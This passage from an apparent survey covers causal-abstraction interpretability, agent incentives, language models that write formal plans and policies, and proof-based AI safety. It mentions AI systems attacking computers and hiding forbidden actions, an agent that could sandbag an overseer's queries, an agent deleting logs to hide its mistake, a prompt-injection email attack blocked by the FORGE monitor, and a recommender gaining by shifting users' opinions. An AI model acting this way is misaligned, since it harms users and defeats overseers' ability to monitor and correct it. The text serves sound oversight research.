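The 2021 method assumed that each variable has neurons of its own, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons store one variable as their sum and another as their difference. In the base run their activations are 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. In the source run they are 5 and 5, so the sum is 10. Copying either neuron's activation from the source run into the base run would change both variables. To swap only the sum, we set the activations to 6 and 4, which add up to 10 and still differ by 2.

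*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns such combinations of neurons by training. The method searches for a rotation of the activations that makes the swaps match the algorithm as often as possible. A rotation is a change of axes, like the one from two neurons to their sum and difference. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network whose weights don't reveal that it follows a certain algorithm, although a learned translation of its activations does.

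In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an improved version to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if an item cost between, say, $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

| Suspected algorithm | Best interchange accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
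|---|---|---|
| Check the price against the lower limit, then decide | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Check both limits separately, then combine the results | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the middle of the range | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Store the whole range as one item | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

In one such swap, the base price lies within its range and the source price lies below its own lower limit. Copying the result of the lower-limit check should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Alpaca's mistakes limit how well any algorithm can score, so 0.85 is about as high as expected. Wu and colleagues also found that the match held when the inputs and instructions changed.

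This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the limits, at least compared with the two other algorithms, but it does not rule out a fifth algorithm that nobody tried. The task was also narrow, because Wu and colleagues left out ranges on which Alpaca made too many errors. And the search had a lot of freedom to find a match, since the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

### When the translation does the work

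How much freedom is too much? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may translate activations into variables in any reversible way, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite pieces of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
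- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the second assumption means that every input produces different activations. A sufficiently complicated translation can use these differences to identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce activations that lead to this answer. The test then succeeds because of the translation, so it reveals nothing about how the network works.

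Sutter and colleagues confirmed the danger with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. In their task, a model must complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights when they used flexible translations. With rotations, they came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model.

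*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. Thomas Icard, who helped develop the method, led the writing. The paper argues that a good explanation must also predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the two pairs are alike in that both match or both differ. If the child does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgements, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. An artificial translation made to fit one set of examples gives no reason to expect this.

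An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply, because their flexible translation failed on names it had not been trained on. The theorem guarantees that a matching translation exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore a real safeguard, though researchers must judge how different those inputs should be.

Another defence is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which add up activations with fixed weights. The 2025 reply reports that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks do, and a researcher who allows only linear translations would miss such variables.

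### A link the network never makes

*Parasite Features* (2026), by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, shows how even a linear translation can join two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like a single mechanism.

A small invented network shows how this happens. One of its activations, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is "man" and 1 if it is "woman", but nothing later in the network uses g. The network outputs "is" when another activation, n, is negative and "are" when n is positive, and n is −1 for both subjects. Gender therefore has no effect on the verb.

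A researcher could instead describe the same two activations by g and a new variable, w = n − 2g. For "man", w is −1 + 2 = 1. The researcher copies g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and leaves w at 1. Converting back gives n = w + 2g = 3, so the network outputs "The man next to the counter are". Gender seems to control the verb only because the researcher defined w in terms of g.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this effect in a real language model. They also examined a more plausible case, two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where researchers had suggested that the model tracks whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which requires a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation made such swaps work.

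Deleting the two directions that the translation had found lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model needed those directions to carry, its accuracy should have fallen much further. This is strong evidence that the model normally carries in some other way, but it is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

A successful swap therefore shows that changing certain activations can control an output, but not that the network normally produces it that way. *Parasite Features* proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so Alpaca's high scores need support from other tests. One such test is deletion, and another is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, where any apparent mechanism must be false. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem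 to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

### What an agent has a reason to influence

Causal abstraction requires a trained network, but causal influence diagrams can help earlier, when people are deciding what to reward a system for. They add variables for the agent's decisions and its reward to an ordinary causal diagram.

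Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to work out which variables an agent could gain by influencing. One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a social-media feed and gets its reward from clicks:

```
posts shown ───► later opinions ───► clicks (reward)
     │                                 ▲
     └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

Suppose a system that recommends posts gets 5 clicks a week from a user by showing moderate posts. Extreme posts get only 4 clicks in the first week, but they change the user's opinions and get 8 in the second. Over two weeks, extreme posts get 12 clicks and moderate posts get 10. If the user's opinions had stayed the same, extreme posts would have got only 4 clicks each week, or 8 in total. The system therefore gains from showing extreme posts only because they change the user's opinions. Everitt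 and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive.

They proved that such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. If there is no such path, a designer can rule out the incentive without knowing the actual numbers. If there is one, whether the incentive exists depends on those numbers.

A designer can remove the path by rewarding the system for predicted clicks, based on opinions that the user held beforehand:

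```
earlier opinions ──► predicted clicks (reward) ◄── posts shown ──► later opinions
```

Extreme posts now earn 8 and moderate posts 10, so the system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. It might still change them by accident, because the arrow from posts to later opinions remains.

This analysis assumes that the diagram is complete. If the system could influence how the designer measures "earlier opinions", for example, it would have another path to the reward. The analysis also assumes that the agent maximizes the stated reward. A real system may fail to find a high-reward strategy, or training may have given it a different goal. The diagram describes what the reward encourages, so it can reveal a bad design but can't show what goal a particular trained model has.

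### Why capable agents must have a world model

People draw these diagrams, but a capable agent may have learned a causal model of its own. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly the best decisions across a large enough range of changes to that environment. If the agent's decisions are always the best possible, the model is exact.

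The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets each day on whether a lawn is wet. On a randomly chosen share q of days, we turn on a sprinkler, which wets the grass with a probability p that we don't know. On all other days we keep the grass dry. The agent knows q but not what we did that day. The chance of wet grass is q × p, so a good agent bets on "wet" when this exceeds one half. If we raise q gradually and the agent switches from "dry" to "wet" at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the other probabilities and the arrows between variables.

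The theorem requires the agent to know how its environment has changed, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, like these bets. In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related result for agents that do affect their environment. If such an agent can see the environment's full state and is good at pursuing goals with many steps, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each result.

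The proof uses goals with two options. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. We tell the agent to pull it 100 times, and to begin by choosing whether to aim for at most k openings or for more than k. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 70, the lever must open the door about 70% of the time. More pulls give a more accurate estimate. An agent that only pursues its next step need not have a model of these probabilities.

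These theorems help explain why sidelined researchers are still interested in world models. A general agent must have one, even if nobody explicitly programs it in. But both proofs rely only on the agent's choices. They show that these choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not where or in what form the agent stores it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes this point about the 2024 theorem and compares it with the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which also proves that a match exists without making it readable.

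In principle, an overseer could reconstruct an agent's world model by asking it questions, without examining the network's interior. Any realistic environment would require a huge number of questions, and the agent would have to do its best on each one. An agent that deliberately chose badly would give the overseer a false model. By contrast, anyone can read a planner's world model before the planner acts.

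### Complete explanations or tools for the present

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. In its December 2026 update by Lindsey, the team instead prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

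Lindsey cites both the growing difficulty of monitoring what models write and the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model and which features of the situation led to its decision.

One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. For each layer, it averages measurements of how small changes in the activations would affect later results, so it too relies on cause and effect. Some of these measurements are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. They report, as an early result, that this version was better at finding the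 intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

A tool like this can be useful without a complete theory of the network, because developers can measure how often it detects behaviour they already know about. They have less reason to trust it on behaviour nobody has seen before, where a full explanation would be most valuable.

Researchers disagree about how far away such explanations are. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026), Cammarata's argument that neurons are mostly readable won enthusiastic support in October, but Chris Potts, who helped develop causal abstraction, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

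*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) offers more concrete evidence from very small networks. It reports that the largest network Hilton's team more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that substantial work on one with 432 had failed. Hilton thinks researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. His standard is demanding, since Gross and colleagues could explain larger networks well enough to shorten a proof, though never completely. Even so, his results support Anthropic's decision not to wait for complete explanations before doing near-term safety work.

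Investigators can often answer a narrower causal question without one. If they suspect that an instruction led a model to hide a mistake, they can remove the instruction, run the model many times, and see whether it still hides the mistake.

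## Language models that write queries, plans and rules for programs to check, 2020–2026

Developers can have a language model translate a request into a query, a plan or a set of rules that a conventional program, such as a database, planner or solver, can run or check. This is an alternative to examining the network's interior. The approach revived semantic parsing and planning, because language models can handle almost any wording and write much of the formal description that people once wrote by hand.

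In *LINC*, a system from 2023, a language model translates premises and a proposed conclusion into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. Each half makes up for a weakness in the other. *Prove What You Can* (2026) points out that a language model reasoning by itself may reach the right answer through steps that don't follow. A theorem prover takes only valid steps, but a single missing premise in the translation can make it fail.

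### Keeping the output inside a grammar

A model that writes freely may leave out a bracket or invent a command. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents both errors. For example, if a model translating "Which states border Texas?" has written "state(x) ∧ borders(x," so far, it cannot finish the query without the closing bracket.

1. The model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, such as 0.5 for "texas", 0.3 for "the", 0.1 for "ohio", and 0.1 for various other words that are not place names.
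2. A separate program that holds the grammar works out which pieces could continue a valid query. Here, only a place name can come next.
3. The program sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest, so "texas" gets 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and "ohio" gets 0.17.
4. The model adds the chosen piece, and the process repeats until the query is complete.

In 2021 Richard Shin and colleagues used this method to turn GPT-3 into a semantic parser with only a few examples. GPT-3 wrote a restricted kind of English, and a grammar paired each sentence with a logical form. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to rules about who may use which files. Its grammar restricts the model's output to a small template, which a compiler turns into a policy. An older program without a language model found the right type of rule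 for only 33–74% of the sentences, depending on the dataset.

The grammar guarantees that a query will run, but not that it matches the question. If a user asks which states border Texas, "borders(x, ohio)" is just as valid as "borders(x, texas)". Unless the grammar gives the model a way to decline, the model will always complete some query, even when there should be no answer.

### Database queries and their faulty answer keys

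Most databases use the query language SQL, so much of semantic parsing has become "text-to-SQL". BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes a leading benchmark of 12,751 question-query pairs about 95 databases. A query counts as correct if it runs and returns the same data as the reference query. The best score rose from 36% in February 2023 to 72% in July 2024. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google's system reached 80.0% in June 2026, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%. Data engineers and database students scored 93.0%.

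These scores are less reliable than they seem because many of the reference answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to flag possible errors, then had SQL experts check each one and look for more. They found errors in 52.8% of 498 BIRD examples and in 62.8% of 121 examples from a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures include ambiguous questions, so not every faulty example has a wrong query. One reference query swapped latitude and longitude. Another was supposed to count pupils in grades 1 to 12 but included kindergarten.

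The researchers then corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The original ranking was only weakly correlated with the corrected one (0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). Image-recognition rankings, by contrast, had stayed largely the same when the dataset changed. A lead of a few points on BIRD is therefore poor evidence that one system understands questions better than another.

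Human checkers missed these errors even though two annotators worked independently on each BIRD example and an expert reviewed the result. Ambiguous requests are simpler to fix, because the model can ask the user what they mean. *BIRD-INTERACT* tests this with 600 tasks in which the model can question a simulated user.

### From failing at five blocks to beating planners

Early language models were poor planners. PlanBench, a test set by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, includes blocks-world problems with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, and these models could not reliably solve even those. Testers also gave the actions and objects unrelated names. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, which uses only the stated preconditions and effects, but some early models could no longer solve a single problem. This suggested that they were relying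 on familiar words.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, planned better than earlier language models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new planning problems of eight kinds, including blocks problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison each had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

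| Model or planner | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner when the problems used normal names and almost matched it when the names were random. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names, so it may have benefited from seeing similar ones in training. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with normal ones. A fair test has therefore contradicted the claim that language models cannot plan, and developers have released stronger models since.

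Classical planners still have advantages over language models. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 lift-scheduling problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Planners also use far less computing power, and some can guarantee the shortest possible plan, which no language model can do alone.

### Who writes the plan and who writes the problem

Even the best model failed on almost a third of the problems, so a system needs a good way to catch bad plans. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and other programs criticise them. In the three-block problem from the section on planning, for example, the model might propose lifting B while C is still on top of it. A validator would report that B is not clear, and the model would try again. This repeats until the validator accepts a plan or the system stops without one. They designed the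 loop for models that could not plan reliably, but it works just as well with better ones, which should need fewer attempts.

A language model can also write the formal problem and leave the search to a planner. This helps when people and programs use different words. If the action model uses "heated" and the goal uses "hot", a classical planner treats them as unrelated facts. *EvoPlan* (2026) combines PDDL planning with Qwen3-32B, an open language model small enough to run locally. It solved 98.5% of 134 household tasks whether or not the words matched. On two versions of a blocks test with disguised names, it solved 74.0% and 78.7% of the problems, while the models that planned directly solved none. Such failures evidently depend on the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on a similar test.

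More modestly, a model can write a heuristic, the estimate of the remaining distance to the goal that guides a planner's search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp have used models to write heuristics as Python programs, and *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) explores other ways for a model to guide a planner. A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it cannot cause the planner to accept an impossible step.

| What the language model writes | What the conventional program guarantees | What can still go wrong |
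|---|---|---|
| The plan, with no check | Nothing | The plan may be impossible or miss the goal |
| The plan, for a validator | An accepted plan reaches the written goal | The model may never find a valid plan, and the goal or world model may be wrong |
| The world model and goal | The plan fits what the model wrote | The model may have misunderstood the request |
| The search heuristic | The plan reaches the written goal | The search may take too long, and the goal or world model may be wrong |

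For an overseer, the most important difference is whether people or the model wrote the goal. The validator compares the model's work with what people asked for if they wrote the goal themselves, but with the model's own reading of the request if the model wrote it.

### Rules that apply before an agent acts

Language models increasingly work as agents, which call tools to send emails, change records or run programs. Developers often put safety rules in the agent's instructions, but the agent may ignore them, or text in a malicious document may lead it to break them. A separate program can instead check each action against rules written in a formal language before the agent takes it.

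Amazon's Cedar is a language for such rules. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each rule permits or forbids an action by a certain kind of user on a certain kind of object, and can add conditions with "when" and "unless". A hospital might write:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Prescribe", resource)
unless { context.allergies_checked };
```

This blocks every prescription unless someone has checked the patient's allergies. Cedar can reject a rule that mentions a nonexistent action or property by checking it against a list of permitted terms, called a schema.

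In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model write rules in the policy language Cedar from an 88-rule safety policy for agents that handle medical records. Cedar's tools rejected drafts with syntax errors or contradictions, and a second model judged whether the rules matched the English policy. Other researchers had written guardrails by hand for only 23 of the 88 rules.

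Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary medical tasks. In 259 of these runs the agent tried to change a record, and the Cedar rules blocked it in 253. Two of the most frequently triggered rules required the agent to restate which patient it meant and to get confirmation before any change. The block rate doesn't measure accuracy, so the test cannot show whether blocking almost every change would protect patients or just make the agent useless. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

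Cedar also judges each request separately, without remembering earlier ones, so a rule about the order of actions needs another program to supply the history. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records which messages and files could have influenced each action. Its rules are in Datalog, an older logical language for databases:

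```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks any action that sends something outside the organisation and depends on both an untrusted source and secret data. Suppose an agent is summarising a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to email company secrets. The agent reads the document, opens a secret file and tries to send an email. The email depends on both files, so FORGE blocks it, whether or not the agent recognised the trick.

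FORGE cut the success rate of such attacks on the AgentDojo test from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. In simulated airline customer service, however, enforcing the rules raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE explains why it blocked an action, so the agent can correct its mistake.

### Checking answers against a written policy

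Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests what a chatbot says rather than what an agent does. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model first turns a company's policy into logical rules. Three models then translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver checks that the translations agree. The system approves the answer only if the rules and premises guarantee the conclusion.

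In one example, a visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season. A chatbot says no, because the discounted ticket costs $35.75 with tax. But the park's rules let visitors buy $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit reduces the discount but brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this option, while two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

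AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The tests by An and colleagues, who mostly work at AWS, give a more complicated picture:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) |
| Three language models that must all agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) |

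An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4% because only 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. The share of approvals that are wrong is more useful to someone who sees an approval. That share was about one in 18 for the formal system and about one in 13 for the three language models, so the formal system made fewer wrong approvals mostly because it approved less often.

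No person had checked the logical rules in this test. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules, which raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. That test had only 62 cases, and people had used some of them while correcting the rules. An and colleagues argue that rejecting too many answers does less harm than approving a wrong one, because a company can send rejected answers to a person or have the chatbot revise them.

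### A valid plan that stops the server

All these systems depend on the translation. Suppose someone tells an agent, "Free some disk space without stopping the server." The language model writes this goal:

```
(:goal (disk-has-space))
```

It then proposes a plan with two steps:

1. Stop the server, which must be running.
2. Delete the server's database, which is possible only while the server is stopped. The disk now has space.

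The validator correctly confirms that each step's preconditions are true and that the plan reaches the goal, so it accepts the plan. The plan still leaves the server down and its data lost.

Adding "server-running" to the goal would make the validator reject this plan, but it would still accept a longer one that restarts the server at the end. The user asked for the server to stay up the whole time, so a translator can include both parts of a request and still weaken one of them. Later versions of PDDL can express the stricter requirement as "(always (server-running))". Neither condition protects the database, a requirement the user probably thought too obvious to mention.

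A separate rule against stopping servers would have caught the mistake if someone had written one. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot recover a condition missing from the policy. Later checks do not help either, because they rely on the translation being correct. Bhat makes this point in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) about a system that checks every step of its work. As a partial remedy, he requires the translator to copy text fields word for word from the original, which prevents it from inventing text.

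### How often translations are wrong, and who notices

A bad translation may fail to run, which is easy to detect, or it may run but mean something else. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore measures these two failures separately. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that run and give the expected result but are still wrong. They used a solver to search for any situation where the translation and a reference version disagree. In the disk example, a situation where the server is stopped and the disk has space satisfies the short goal but not the full one, so the two goals are not equivalent.

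Of 950 translations written by language models, 260 (27%) gave the expected result but did not match the reference. Some may have been acceptable, because a reference can be incomplete or reflect only one of several reasonable readings. The count also combines missing conditions with other mistakes, such as replacing "more than" with "less than", so it does not measure how often models drop a condition.

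*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites an older study in which a model translated only 38 of 150 mathematical statements perfectly. Some tests may make translation look easier than it is. The models in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) received a complete list of variables, which removed a hard part of the task. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) calls the language in an existing planning benchmark simplistic and unrealistic.

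A natural safeguard is to translate the formal version back into English and compare it with the request. Singh and colleagues found that an automated version of this check scored only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a larger set of translations, a check of whether repeated translations agreed scored 0.86, and a language model they trained to spot mismatches scored 0.96. The trained model is the most promising of these, but relying on it means trusting one neural network to check another.

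People also need help checking rules. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked participants to review changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time with a tool that described which requests a policy would allow. The tool works out the allowed requests exactly, has a language model simplify the description, and rejects the simpler version if it matches too few of the same requests. People seem to judge a rule better by its consequences than by its text. For the disk example, a similar tool could warn the user that the goal allows plans that stop the server.

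Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a correct conclusion can mislead, because people often infer more from a statement than logic allows. If an agent has deleted all the backups, the statement "I deleted some backups" is logically true, but anyone reading it would assume that others remain.

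### What a checked plan leaves out

A formal plan has a clear advantage over a model's written reasoning because it determines what happens. If the system runs only the approved steps, an overseer who reads them knows what the agent will do. Written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* cites research in which testers planted different kinds of hints. When hints of some kinds determined a reasoning model's answer, the model disclosed this only 25% of the time.

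In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) calls for more systems to have readable checkpoints that later steps depend on. In a customer-service system, for example, a person could inspect and change the amount of a refund before the system pays it. Yang concedes that most systems of this kind work only in narrow fields. The advantage is also limited to the formal part of the system. A language model can misstate the solver's result when reporting it to the user, so the user should see the original result as well.

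Checking a plan does not show why the model proposed it. Suppose an agent has to free disk space without stopping the server, and it plans to delete last month's logs, which record a mistake it made. The plan meets both requirements, so it passes the validator whether the agent chose those logs to hide the mistake or only because they were the largest files. To find out which, an overseer needs evidence from outside the plan. The model's written reasoning might provide it, or the overseer could remove the record of the mistake and see whether the agent still chooses those logs.

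## The proposal to deploy AI only with proofs of safety, 2023–2026

Developers attach validators and monitors to AI agents to check the agents' actions against written goals and rules. In 2023 and 2024, several prominent researchers went further and proposed that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system without a mathematical guarantee that its effects on the world will be acceptable.

*Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) set out the boldest version of the proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Even the most intelligent AI cannot get a false proof past a sound proof checker, so Tegmark and Omohundro wanted dangerous machines, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, to operate only with a proof of safety, and computer chips to run only certified programs. The proposal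 assumes that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

### World model, specification and verifier

A year later, both men and 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a broader family of methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). These methods combine three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

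The drug pump from the first section shows why a proof about outputs is not enough. Suppose the pump gives 80 mg every eight hours, and a patient can tolerate at most 200 mg in the body. Healthy kidneys remove half the drug between doses, so the amount after each dose levels off at 160 mg, with 80 mg left over and 80 mg new. Failing kidneys might remove only a fifth. The amount then climbs towards 400 mg, although no dose exceeds the pump's 80 mg limit. To prove that the patient is safe, the verifier needs a model of the kidneys.

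Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
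| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that also looks at the AI's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

For strong guarantees, the proposal calls for a verifier of at least grade 8, which can measure how much it has not yet covered. Most behavioural tests of leading models would rank between 1 and 4. The proof of the seL4 kernel would get a 9, because it is sound but far too long to read. The grades for different components have to be considered together. The pump's 80 mg limit would earn the top grade for its world model because it holds whatever happens to the patient, but it does not protect someone with failing kidneys.

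The argument for going beyond tests is that testers cannot try everything. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridge example is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because engineers made bridges safer with approximate models and safety margins.

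### A strong proof about an uncertain model

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million, provided the world model is right. Suppose there is also a one in a hundred chance that the model leaves out something that matters. The proof tells us nothing about that case, so we have to allow for certain harm:

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall guarantee therefore limits the chance of failure to about one in a hundred. Making the model ten times less likely to be wrong would reduce that chance tenfold, but a proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it.

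The true risk may be much lower, because many omissions are harmless. If only one omission in a hundred led to harm, the total risk would be about one in 10,000. But somebody has to estimate that fraction without help from the proof. We could test the model instead, but to show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one use in a million, we would need about three million uses without a failure, under constant conditions.

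Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a safety guarantee is only as good as the model it relies on. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that acts once a minute, with ε at one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.4% for an hour, 87% for a day and 36% for a week.

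This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Renewal helps only if people use what happened in each hour to correct the model, because otherwise 168 hourly guarantees of 99.4% still multiply to 36% for the week.

### The critics

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Many came from Andrew Dickson, who argued that a proof can apply only to a simplified, approximate and uncertain representation of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that the computer would keep working if a transistor failed.

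A proof about physical events would also need detailed measurements of the initial conditions, and someone would have to show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. Dickson thought it much more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates. He expected AI to help with proofs, but he thought modelling and specification were the hardest parts, and that AI's help with those might come too late.

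Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, made a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that if a safety proof depends on a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the proof's advocates still have to convince everyone else that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and explaining why each failure would or wouldn't happen.

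Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for current verifiers. Some advocates hope to avoid this problem by using AI only as a tool that writes verified software. He argued that anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that repeatedly prompts it for the best next action and carries out the answer. He wants formal methods to be part of safety research, and objects mainly to claims that they could replace the rest.

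### What the reply answers

Ammann's main answer is that a model can be accurate without being exact. The pump's model could assume only that the kidneys remove at least a fifth of the drug between doses. A dose of 40 mg is then safe for every patient the model covers, because the amount in the body never exceeds 200 mg. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot.

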